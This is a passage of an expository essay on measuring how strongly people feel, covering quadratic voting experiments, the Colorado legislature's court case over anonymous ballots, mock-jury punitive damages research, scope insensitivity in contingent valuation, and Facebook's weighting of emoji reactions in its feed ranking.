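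Credits also give power to whoever writes the ballot. Suppose the council adds a proposal to shut the clinic, which would harm each of the 40 opponents of the street closure by ten units and leave everyone else unaffected. The 40 now have to spend credits defending the clinic, which leaves each of them only about 2.9 votes against the street closure, and it passes by 190 votes to 114. If people bought votes with money instead, the clinic proposal would have made little difference to the street vote, at least among people who could afford to vote on both.

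One remedy is to give everyone an ordinary vote on each issue as well as their credits, so that people who have spent their credits elsewhere still have a say. This limits the damage but moves the system back towards majority rule. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten see some benefit in the problem for surveys, because researchers have to choose a list of issues that reflects the trade-offs people really face. They had not tested how much a different list would change the answers.

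### Four California propositions

In the second half of the survey in which 647 Californians divided 100 points among four ballot proposals, Casella and Sanchez gave one sample a simplified quadratic ballot and the other a ballot with storable votes, a rival system that Casella had developed. With storable votes, everyone casts one regular vote on each proposal and then adds a single bonus vote to any one of them. One bonus vote is enough because, in a large electorate, people who had several would do best to put them all on the same proposal.

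The quadratic ballot let respondents cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. Voting for only one proposal doubled a respondent's influence on it but halved their total voting weight. To make the choices matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposal that passed.

All eight results were the same as under majority rule, including the narrow defeat of the immigration proposal, which was the wrong result judged by the points. Under storable votes the proposal lost by 181 votes to 170, when it should have passed. *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions* (2019), the working paper behind the article, shows why. Opponents were more willing than supporters to spend their bonus vote on the proposal when they cared less about it. Those who did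 so had given it 43.7 points on average, compared with 55.9 for supporters. This difference involved few people and may have been due to chance.

Two samples give little evidence of how often a minority would win, so the researchers simulated 10,000 electorates from each by drawing respondents at random, with replacement. They tried four assumptions about how people vote, ranging from the choices respondents actually made to the best ones in theory. They measured welfare by adding up the points people had given to proposals on which their side won. In the table, 0% is the welfare expected from tossing a coin for each proposal and 100% is the highest possible.

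| Average across the four assumptions | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one minority victory | 35% | 30% |
| Welfare under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Welfare under the new system | 85% | 98% |
| Simulations with a minority victory in which welfare fell | 11% | 31% |

The last row counts inefficient minority victories, in which the smaller side won and the result was worse as measured by the respondents' own points. When the simulations used people's actual choices, the figures rose to 28% for storable votes and 36% for quadratic voting.

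Quadratic voting looks worse than storable votes on this measure largely because majority rule already did well in its sample, which left little to gain and plenty of room for error. When Casella and Sanchez pooled the two samples and simulated voting under the three assumptions that didn't need actual choices, the rates were 13% for quadratic voting and 14% for storable votes. Some of the errors came from how people used the ballot. Forty percent chose the single heavy vote, though theory recommended it for only 24%. In the working paper, adding regular votes to the quadratic ballot greatly reduced the number of inefficient victories with little loss of average welfare.

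Quadratic voting's average gains over majority rule were not statistically significant. The test also favored quadratic voting, because it measured outcomes in points scaled to the same total for everyone. It therefore could not have detected harm to people who had more at stake than others across all four proposals.

### Asking people how much they care

Survey researchers have a simpler way to measure intensity: they ask people directly. The standard tool is the Likert item, on which people choose an answer from a scale such as "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour". Researchers sometimes add an importance item, a question about how important the issue is to the respondent personally. Both let people claim to care deeply about everything. In a quadratic survey, people instead spend credits on votes for or against each policy.

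Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, randomly assigned registered American voters to a Likert survey (1,095 completed it), a quadratic survey (1,048) or both (1,055). Both surveys covered the same ten policies, and the quadratic survey gave people 100 credits to spend on votes. People revised their answers about five times in the quadratic survey and once in the Likert survey. Among those who took both, 13.1% gave the strongest answer on at least eight of the ten Likert items, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight issues in the quadratic survey.

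This is weak evidence of the thoughtfulness and moderation that Quarfoot and colleagues see in it. Casting three votes on each of ten issues would use 90 credits, so hardly anyone could be much more extreme on every issue, whatever they felt. People must have made some of their revisions just to free up credits for other issues. The researchers also noticed that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on an issue, and suspected that some had used spare credits on issues they had no opinion about.

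The better evidence comes from asking people which issues they wanted more information on in order to take action. Of the answers at the top of the Likert scale, 42.3% came with such a request. The figure for three or more votes in favour was almost the same, at 42.8%, but this group could be divided further by number of votes. People who cast exactly three votes requested information less often than the group average, and those who cast more requested it more often. However, people could request information without giving anything up.

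Cavaillé and colleagues used tougher tests. In October 2018 they randomly assigned 3,551 American adults, from a panel designed to represent the population, to answer questions about ten policies with Likert items, Likert items plus importance items, or a quadratic survey with 100 credits. They then told respondents that 40 of them would win $100 and asked how much of it they would donate to a group on either side of the debates over gun control and immigration. Whatever they didn't donate, they could keep. (The researchers later discovered that they couldn't legally pass on the donations, so the winners received the full amount.)

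Four months later, 1,569 of the respondents took part in a second round. They could write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They also learned that another participant had backed one cause they were likely to support and one they were likely to oppose, and could then reduce a gift to that person.

All three methods helped to predict who would act. The researchers compared them by measuring how much behaviour changed, in standard deviations, between the lowest and highest answers on each scale. For donations on gun control, the change was 0.59 larger with the quadratic survey than with Likert items alone, and 0.20 larger with Likert and importance items together. The figures were 0.37 and 0.19 for immigration, and 0.68 and 0.38 for letters about abortion. For letters about the minimum wage, neither method was detectably better than Likert items alone.

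The quadratic survey usually did best, but its lead over importance items was clear only for gun donations. For immigration donations the lead could have been chance, and the second round's sample was too small to tell the two methods apart overall. The noise in the quadratic answers also rose along with the signal. The researchers suggest that importance items may be good enough for issues that aren't highly politicised. On partisan issues, they expect people to say that something is extremely important because their party says so, and a limited budget makes this harder to do.

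These comparisons are between different people, so they bear on whether someone who casts six votes on gun control cares more about it than someone who casts two. On average, the person casting more votes does seem to care more, even though credits in theory reveal only each person's own priorities. Perhaps most people's total stakes are similar enough for priorities to be a fair guide to how much they care. The average could still hide people who care intensely about all ten issues but had only enough credits for three votes on each. Cavaillé and colleagues raise this problem, and also point out that people mean different things by "extremely important".

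Defining preference intensity as how likely someone is to take costly action captures only one kind of intensity. A person with little money or time may be unlikely to act even on a policy that would change her life. Still, the quadratic survey partly reflected who stood to gain. Almost everyone strongly favoured equal pay on the Likert item, but people who spent more votes on it in the quadratic survey were more likely to be women.

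Better measurement may make no difference to decisions. Bassetti, Chen and Dias's *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?* reports a pilot in Brisbane that gave councillors summaries of residents' views from either quadratic or Likert surveys. The councillors' votes followed residents' views about equally closely in both groups, with slopes of 0.74 and 0.71. With fewer than thirty councillors, the study could have detected only a large difference.

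### How much work is it?

Quadratic surveys take more effort than Likert surveys. In a study by Quarfoot and colleagues, the quadratic group first had to watch a 90-second video, then spent 132 seconds on the ten policies, compared with 102 seconds for the Likert group. The quadratic group rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for the Likert group, and some complained that the budget stopped them from saying what they felt. Completion rates were nearly equal, at 65% for the quadratic survey and 68% for the Likert survey. Cavaillé and colleagues found a larger difference, with 6% of people dropping out of the quadratic survey and 1% dropping out of the others.

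Real ballots can be much longer than ten items, which makes the problem worse. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to help by having people sort the options one at a time into positive, neutral and negative piles before spending their credits. They compared this with an ordinary list, using either 6 or 24 options, and assigned ten people to each of the four combinations. Afterwards, participants rated their mental workload from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire.

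| Median workload | 6 options | 24 options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 39.0 | 33.9 |
| Sort first, then vote | 29.9 | 42.7 |

Sorting seemed to make the short survey easier and the long one harder, though with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. Oddly, people found the ordinary list less taxing with 24 options than with 6, perhaps because they stopped trying to weigh them all. People who sorted the 24 options before voting moved around the list less and spent longer on each option, but made about as many changes as those who didn't sort. From this and interviews, Cheng and colleagues conclude that sorting shifted effort from operating the survey to deciding what mattered. If so, a higher workload could be a good sign, but a legislature or website that asked people to do this regularly would still have to persuade them to accept the extra work.

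### The Colorado legislature

Colorado House Democrats used quadratic voting in 2019 to set priorities among 107 bills. Many more bills need money each year than the state budget can cover. The Durango Herald reported that the votes let party leaders plan their strategy with fewer public disagreements. Senate Democrats adopted the system too.

The Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024) describes how legislators used quadratic voting. RadicalxChange, an outside organisation, emailed them links to a website that listed pending bills in four categories. The legislators voted separately and anonymously. RadicalxChange added up the votes, sent the totals to the legislature and destroyed the individual ballots. The totals didn't determine whether any bill passed, since each still had to go through hearings, debates and an ordinary vote.

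In July 2023 David Fornof, a citizen, and the Public Trust Institute, which The Colorado Sun (2024) describes as a conservative political nonprofit, sued the legislature's leaders. They argued that the secret ballots violated the state's open meetings law. The legislators replied that they had not met or discussed anything, and that the results were a snapshot of support. They called anonymity a critical part of the exercise.

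Judge David Goldberg ruled against the legislators on 5 January 2024. He held that ranking bills is part of making policy, that sending votes one at a time to a third party amounted to a meeting, and that the law forbids secret ballots. He wrote that a legislator's priorities reveal strategy, alliances and "trading relationships", and might conflict with what the legislator has told constituents. He called quadratic voting a useful tool and barred the legislators only from using it "without full transparency". The Senate president, Steve Fenberg, had already said that Senate Democrats would probably stop using it, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Lawmakers’ use of anonymous ‘quadratic voting’ system violates Colorado’s open meetings law*.

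The ruling is easy to defend because voters want to know what their representatives are doing, but secrecy protects quadratic voting against its most serious weakness.

### Collusion

Ten votes from one person cost £100, but one vote from each of ten people costs £10 in total. A group can exploit this by agreeing that each member will buy votes as if the whole group's stake were their own. If n members each have a stake of u, each buys pnu/2 votes, n times as many as they would buy alone.

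In the street vote with money, the closure lost by 30 votes to 60. If nine of its 60 supporters make such a pact, each buys 4.5 votes. Together with the other 51 supporters, they have 66 votes, and the closure passes. Lalley and Weyl's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that voters act alone.

Each member of the pact has a reason to cheat. She is supposed to spend £20.25, but if she secretly goes back to half a vote, she saves £20 and lowers the chance of the closure by four percentage points, which costs her £4. If the ballot is secret, members can't catch each other cheating, so a pact among strangers should fail. Members of a union or a congregation might still keep to it out of loyalty. A secret ballot also doesn't stop one person with ten fake accounts, because that person controls all of them. An online vote therefore needs a reliable way to check that each account belongs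 to a different person.

Legislators can still trade votes when they vote with credits. Suppose two legislators each care about only one bill. Alone, each would spend 100 credits to cast ten votes for her own bill. If they agree to support each other's bills, each can spend 98 credits to cast seven votes for each bill, and each bill gets 14 votes. With a secret ballot, neither could check whether the other had kept her promise, but they can if ballots are public, as the Denver court requires.

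## Mock juries that rated outrage and set damages

The amounts that jurors decide a company should pay vary enormously, even when the jurors agree about how badly it behaved. Jurors usually aren't trying to gain extra influence, unlike legislators who trade votes to get more than their credits allow.

In an American civil trial, a jury can award compensatory damages to cover the injured person's losses and add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others. An Alabama jury awarded a doctor who had unknowingly bought a repainted BMW $4,000 in compensatory damages and $4 million in punitive damages. The state's supreme court cut the punitive damages to $2 million, and in 1996 the US Supreme Court ruled that this was still grossly excessive.

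Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein ran an experiment to find the source of this variation, which they reported in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) and, for lawyers, in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997). They recruited 899 adults from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which a customer had sued a firm over an injury and already won $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied the size of the firm and, in four cases, the severity of the injury, which made 28 versions. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, and a second rated how severely the firm should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

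The researchers simulated a jury by drawing twelve people's answers to a case at random and taking the median as the verdict; the participants never met as juries. They did this for all 28 versions, repeated it with new draws, and measured how closely the two sets of verdicts matched. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) also calculated how much of the variation in individual answers came from differences between the cases, rather than from differences between people or from noise.

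| Question | Correlation between juries of 12 | Correlation between juries of 30 | Variation due to the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| How outrageous? | 0.87 | 0.95 | 29% |
| How severe a punishment? | 0.89 | 0.97 | 49% |
| How many dollars? | 0.42 | 0.80 | 6% |

Juries of twelve largely agreed about outrage and punishment but not about money. For the case with the highest punishment ratings, the 95% range for simulated awards was $500,000 to $15 million.

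Average punishment ratings were also similar across social groups. Men and women, black, white and Hispanic participants, and people of different ages and incomes ranked the cases in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96. Women were slightly more severe than men.

But "shared outrage" describes groups better than individuals. Most of the variation in individual outrage ratings was unrelated to which case people were judging, so two people chosen at random could easily disagree. Averages and medians hide this because individual differences cancel out. Sunstein and colleagues also warn that the agreement may not extend beyond faulty products to, say, racial discrimination. Exxon paid for the experiment, and a large company has an interest in evidence that juries set damages erratically, although the researchers say Exxon bore no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions.

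### One judgement, two amounts

Psychologists who study hearing sometimes ask people to rate the loudness of sounds with numbers. They usually start by playing a tone and telling everyone to call it, say, 10. Without this reference number, called a modulus, people choose their own. One listener might call a tone 200 while another calls it 10. If both hear the next tone as two and a half times as loud, the first will call it 500 and the second 25, even though they agree about the ratio.

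Sunstein and colleagues argue that jurors are like listeners who have no modulus. The dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and nobody tells jurors what a moderately bad case is worth. In its simplest form, the model is

$$A_{ij} = m_i \, s_j$$

where A_ij is the amount juror i awards in case j, s_j is the severity of punishment that everyone thinks the case deserves, and m_i is the juror's private multiplier.

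Suppose Frances's multiplier is $50,000 and Greg's is $1 million. They judge two cases, one about an exploding bottle and one about a heater its maker knew was dangerous.

| | Bottle (severity 2) | Heater (severity 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Frances | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Greg | $2 million | $5 million |

Greg and Frances agree that the heater case is two and a half times as bad as the bottle case. But if Greg judges the bottle and Frances judges the heater, the bottle company pays eight times as much as the heater company. Averaging their awards would still give Greg more influence, because his award makes up 95% of the total in each case.

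If private multipliers cause most of the trouble, we should be able to remove it by ranking each person's awards from lowest to highest, since Frances and Greg rank the two cases the same way. When Kahneman and colleagues did this, the share of variation due to the cases rose from 6% to 51%, close to the 58% for ranked punishment ratings. Taking logarithms, which turns the multiplier into a constant added to all of a person's answers, raised it to 42%. (Logarithms also shrink the few gigantic awards, so private multipliers may not deserve all the credit.)

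The multipliers may still be meaningful. Greg might award more because he believes companies ignore small penalties, or because he is angrier. Kahneman and colleagues found that the size of people's awards didn't correlate significantly with their demographics or with the importance they attached to malice or harm, but they accept that they can't tell how much of the variation is arbitrary. On the rating scale, Frances and Greg might both give a case 5 out of 6 although he is much angrier, because the scale stops at 6. As with normalisation in voting, a method that removes differences in how people use numbers can also remove differences in how much they care.

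### Choosing the multiplier for the jury

Sunstein and colleagues suggest that juries could rate how severe the punishment should be and the court could convert the rating into dollars. They estimated a conversion formula from their participants' answers and used it to predict the median award in each case. For 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings of twelve-person juries came closer to that median than the awards of juries that set dollar amounts themselves. In the typical case, the error was less than half as large. The researchers built and tested the formula on the same participants, which makes it look more accurate than it is, but the advantage is large.

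A court could instead give jurors a modulus, such as past awards for similar injuries. In an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues, awards for pain and suffering varied much less when people knew what others had received for similar injuries. With this approach, the dollar value of a given severity is based on past awards, while the conversion formula bases it on the public's median.

Consistent awards can still be the wrong size. On one economic view, punitive damages should make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes paying. If a company causes $200,000 of harm each time and pays in only one case out of four, it should pay $800,000 in that case, of which $600,000 is punitive. This calculation doesn't involve outrage. In *Outrage heuristic*, a later essay on this research, Sunstein argues that a criminal justice system that relies on ordinary people's moral psychology will make serious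 and systematic errors from a utilitarian point of view. Someone who thinks punishment should express a community's moral judgement needn't consider them errors.

### What discussion did to the verdicts

Real jurors talk to each other before they decide, so *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) tested the effect of discussion with more than 500 mock juries and over 3,000 participants. Discussion made ratings on the punishment scale more extreme, raising high ones and lowering low ones. Dollar awards tended to end up higher than the median juror had wanted beforehand, and they became even less predictable.

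The researchers attribute the rise in awards to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that whoever wants to push the amount up has the easier case to make. A juror who wants $10 million can say that a big company won't notice anything less, while one who wants $1 million has to explain why a company that hurt someone deserves a lighter penalty. If most of the jurors rating a company's behavior already think it was terrible, most of the arguments they hear from each other will support that view.

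A more extreme rating isn't necessarily worse. In the first experiment, participants judged one case before seeing the others, and they tended to rate a case nearer the middle of the scale when they judged it alone. Comparing cases made the serious ones look more serious and the mild ones milder. Sunstein and colleagues regarded this as an improvement, and discussion may have had some of the same effect. Discussion's effect on dollar awards is harder to defend, because it made the amount depend more on which jury a company happened to face.

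So a designer who wants people's considered judgements can't assume that discussion will produce them, because it may instead strengthen their initial reactions.

Comparing two cases can usefully change how outrageous each seems. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 114 people set punitive damages against a company whose faulty safety cap had led to a child's serious injury, a company that had committed business fraud, or both. The fraud had caused a far larger financial loss. Among people who saw only one case, the median award was $2 million for the injury and $5 million for the fraud. Among those who saw both, the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $0.5 million for the fraud, and three quarters awarded more for the injury.

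### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Strength of feeling can measure what is at stake only if it rises with the stakes, and in the jury experiment outrage did not. Participants rated the company's behaviour as equally outrageous whether the injury was severe or mild, which makes sense because the company had done the same thing in both cases. Punishment ratings rose slightly with the harm, and average awards rose from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. The outrage ratings therefore reflected the company's conduct but not how much the customer had lost.

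The best-known evidence that feeling neglects quantity comes from contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as clean air or the survival of a species. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon expected officials to use such a survey to put a price on the damage, and hired a team to study the method. The team told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992). Some read that 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the amount rose by 10% when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

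Kahneman and colleagues say this happens because people respond to a typical example. The question brings to mind an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and the image is much the same whether 2,000 birds are dying or 200,000. Researchers call this insensitivity to scope, and other studies have found similar results. People in Britain would pay only 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many injuries. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect just one.

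Quantity has more influence when people can see it vary, but even then they may not use it correctly. In unpublished research by Kahneman and Ritov, people judged declines of different sizes in the populations of several species. They considered larger declines more important, but the size of the decline made about the same difference whether or not they found the species appealing. If they were judging the total loss, it should have made more difference for the appealing species.

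Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, replies that insensitivity to scope is possible but usually avoidable. Respondents may take a small, vaguely described programme as a symbol of environmental protection in general, or doubt that anyone would carry it out. Better surveys can reduce both problems. Carson counts more than thirty tests that compared separate groups of people, and argues that insensitivity isn't the typical result. Critics often cite Kahneman's claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect all of Ontario's lakes than to protect those in one small region, but Carson points out that Kahneman's own graph showed a difference of about 50%.

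Asking one person about both quantities doesn't always make their answers reflect the difference. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), when separate groups were each asked about one programme, people would pay significantly more for a comprehensive programme than for part of it. People who were asked about both would not pay significantly more for the comprehensive one. This surprised the researchers, since we would expect someone who sees both programmes to notice that one is larger.

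Much of the disagreement is about how much sensitivity is enough. A study passes Carson's test if people will pay more to get more, by any amount. In a study of drinking water that Carson and Robert Mitchell described, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the amount people would pay by a factor of four, from $3.78 to $15.23. That passes the test, and people may have good reasons not to pay in proportion. They have limited incomes, and saving a species may matter more to them than the exact number of birds. But a designer who used the payments to judge how much was at stake would treat the larger risk as four times as serious as the smaller one, when it was 600 times as likely to kill.

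### Ratings that predict what people do

People may know more about what is at stake in their own lives than in a distant oil pond. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used about 700,000 observations of people who rated their feelings in repeated surveys. The data covered 34 years in Germany, 25 in the UK and 20 in Australia, according to Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*. People who gave low ratings were later more likely to leave their neighbourhoods, partners or jobs, and to go to hospital. A single number for how people felt had more predictive power than a set of socioeconomic facts about them. For example, people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

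One more point of job satisfaction lowered the chance of quitting by roughly the same amount at the bottom of the scale as at the top. We would expect this if each point stood for an equal change in feeling, as cardinal data require. But it isn't proof, because the chance of quitting may not rise in equal steps with unhappiness. A small loss of satisfaction might matter more to someone who is already miserable, while miserable people might also bunch their answers together, and the two effects could cancel out.

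Individuals may also use the scale differently even if the average relationship is a straight line. According to Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, we can compare people's ratings only if a given number means the same thing for all of them, and the new evidence does little to show that it does. Kaiser adds that the results may not hold in poorer countries.

*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that we should ask how close to cardinal ratings come, not just whether they are ordinal or cardinal. How close they need to be depends on what we want to do with them. If people differ at random in how they use a scale, the differences will largely cancel out when we compare the average satisfaction of two cities, but not when we use one person's rating to decide how much weight that person gets.

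### Correcting for how people use a scale

One way to deal with this is to measure each person's use of the scale separately. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) used calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. If two people answer such a question differently, they probably use the scale differently.

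Suppose we show Hana and Idris the same two grey squares and ask how dark each one is, from 0 to 10. Hana says 2 and 8, while Idris says 4 and 7. Assuming they see the same greys, Idris fits into three points what Hana spreads over six. We can convert his answers to her scale with

$$\text{Hana's scale} = 2 \times (\text{Idris's rating} - 3)$$

which turns his 4 into 2 and his 7 into 8. If Idris's satisfaction with his life falls from 7 to 5, the formula makes this a fall from 8 to 4 on Hana's scale. His loss is twice as large as it first appeared.

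Some designers apply range normalisation to the scores of people who rate AI answers. If Idris's ratings stay close together because his life is uneventful, this method would exaggerate his ups and downs. The grey squares avoid this mistake because they don't depend on what has happened to him.

Benjamin and colleagues found that people differed substantially in how they used scales, and that these differences were related to demographic characteristics, so they wouldn't cancel out when we compare groups. Correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses of well-being but not others.

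The correction assumes that Idris compresses his feelings the same way he compresses shades of grey. He might be cautious about calling a square very dark but willing to call himself very unhappy. If he and Hana use the scale identically but he feels everything twice as strongly, their answers about the squares will match and the correction will leave their ratings unchanged.

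## Facebook's extra weight for emoji reactions

Researchers can correct the number in a rating from 0 to 10, but a tap on an angry face comes with no number, so anyone who wants to count it must first decide how much weight to give it. Facebook had to decide this in February 2016, when it added five reactions to the like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". Krug (2016), in *Reactions Now Available Globally*, told users to hold down the like button and pick one.

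At first, Facebook treated every reaction as a like, a sign that the user wanted more posts of the same type. A year later it announced that reactions were an even stronger sign and would count "a little more than Likes", as Social Media Today's *Do you encourage fans to react to your Facebook posts?* reported. From 2017 they actually counted five times as much. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported this figure from internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager.

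Facebook reasoned that choosing a reaction takes an extra step, so a person who does it must feel more strongly than one who just taps "like". Facebook also believed that posts with many reactions kept people on the site. One employee asked whether the new weight would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to Nieman Lab (2021). A colleague replied that it was possible.

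Even if the theory is right about how strongly people feel, they may not want more of what made them feel that way. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once suggested to a user that people could use the angry face to show that they disliked something. But Facebook's software counted an angry reaction as a reason to show more of the same.

### Where the numbers came from

In 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less. Facebook responded by reorganising its News Feed around a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), launched in January 2018. Its staff had little more than a month to choose the metric's weights. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Staff also used results from experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments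 to predict how many more posts people would write if they received more feedback.

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words. Facebook could then multiply the comment's points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's insult of five different words therefore earned 9 points, compared with a like's basic value of 1.

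The survey measured something close to considered importance, but the weights only loosely matched its results. People cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The experiments measured what gets people to post more, which was useful to a company worried about a decline in posting but doesn't show how strongly the person who tapped the emoji felt. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the documents also don't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Congratulations and abuse from a friend could earn the same 30 points.

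### Two posts under the old and new weights

For each user, Facebook's software predicts how likely a post is to draw each type of response, weights the predictions and adds them up. If we ignore everything except likes and angry reactions, the score is

$$\text{score} = P(\text{like}) + w \, P(\text{angry})$$

where w is the weight of an angry reaction. Suppose that 1,000 similar users would give one post 100 likes and another post 30 angry reactions. Multiplying the scores by 1,000 gives these totals:

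| Period | w | 100 likes | 30 angry reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 2017 | 5 | 100 | 150 |
| 2018 | 4 | 100 | 120 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 100 | 45 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The angry post ranks higher whenever the weight w is above about 3.3, so the 2018 cut in w from 5 to 4 would not have changed the order.

Even if angry faces count for nothing, as in the last row, the angry post may still outscore the one with 100 likes, because angry people also write comments. If four of the 30 each write a friend a comment of five words or more, they add 120 points at the 2018 rate.

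Facebook's scores had no upper limit, like the dollar scale that confused mock jurors. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that some posts could reach a billion. When Facebook's software flagged a post as harmful, it could halve the score, but a post with a billion points would still be at the top of the feed.

### From five points to none

The 2018 cut applied to all five reactions, but by 2019 Facebook's researchers had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political posts that contained misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news, and on health misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. They also warned that political figures were weaponising the angry reaction. In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionate anger, though Merrill and Oremus could not tell from the documents how widely the company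 used it or whether it worked.

In July, staff began to discuss counting "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions as a single like or as nothing. All three were more common on toxic posts and misinformation. A later version of the proposal kept "love" and "sad" at four likes. At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to apply these measures worldwide. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution" had won by not distinguishing between emotions.

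But equal weights also reflect a judgement about emotions, because they treat an angry face as just as good a reason to show someone a post as a heart. The better argument for keeping the weight on angry reactions came from an employee, who pointed out that protest movements against corrupt regimes might depend on posts that make people angry. A report of police shooting at a crowd ought to make people angry, but if angry reactions have zero weight, each one does less to spread the report than a like does to spread a trivial post.

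In 2020 further research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook cut the weight of all five reactions to 1.5 likes each. On 15 September, staff learned of a further plan to cut the angry reaction to zero around 1 October. Merrill and Oremus report that "love" and "sad" rose to two likes at the same time. According to a document that Metz quotes, the team also considered 0.5 for the angry reaction and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public before choosing zero.

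Facebook's data scientists found that after the change, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. That may be too strong, because Facebook changed other things in the same overhaul. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and which people had used to push posts up the feed. Facebook had also already cut the angry reaction's weight from five to 1.5, so the final cut to zero was much smaller than the full drop from five.

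Facebook was less willing to make changes that threatened engagement. One part of the formula raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook removed this boost for political and health posts after tests showed that doing so reduced false content. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that when a team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The MSI metric counted comments and reshares, so a change that discouraged them would almost certainly fail this test, even if it left users better off.

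### The objection that love outnumbered anger

Critics complained that the Washington Post's headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", made Facebook seem to have singled out anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that all five reactions had the same weight and that readers could easily miss this. (Its own rewrite says that only "angry" fell to four points in 2018, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that all five reactions did.) The Cato Institute added that it makes sense to give more weight to reactions people choose less often, because they signal stronger interest.

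The totals support the critics. According to a 2020 document, people clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At five points per click, "love" would add 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion. So the formula did far more to promote posts that people loved than posts that made them angry.

But the feed ranks individual posts, and a political post with hundreds of angry reactions gets five points for each of them regardless of how many hearts people give to wedding photos. Posts that people merely liked lost out. Anger was concentrated on misinformation and toxic posts, so those posts got an unusually large share of the boost from angry reactions. The problem was that love and anger counted equally. Cato's point about rare reactions doesn't answer this, because an angry face may well be a stronger signal than a like, but it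 can mean that the user wants to see less.

### What publishers and parties did next

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed's "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". A Facebook researcher then found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and found the same problem at 13 other publishers.

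One Polish political party's social media team also told Facebook that, by its estimate, the change had taken its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These accounts come from people who had something to gain by blaming Facebook's algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties might have wanted an excuse for attacking their opponents. The parties were also responding to the weights on comments and reshares, so we can't tell how much the emoji contributed. But if the accounts are roughly right, Facebook's 2019 data on reactions partly reflected what publishers had learned to post in 2018.

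### Likes that teach people to express outrage

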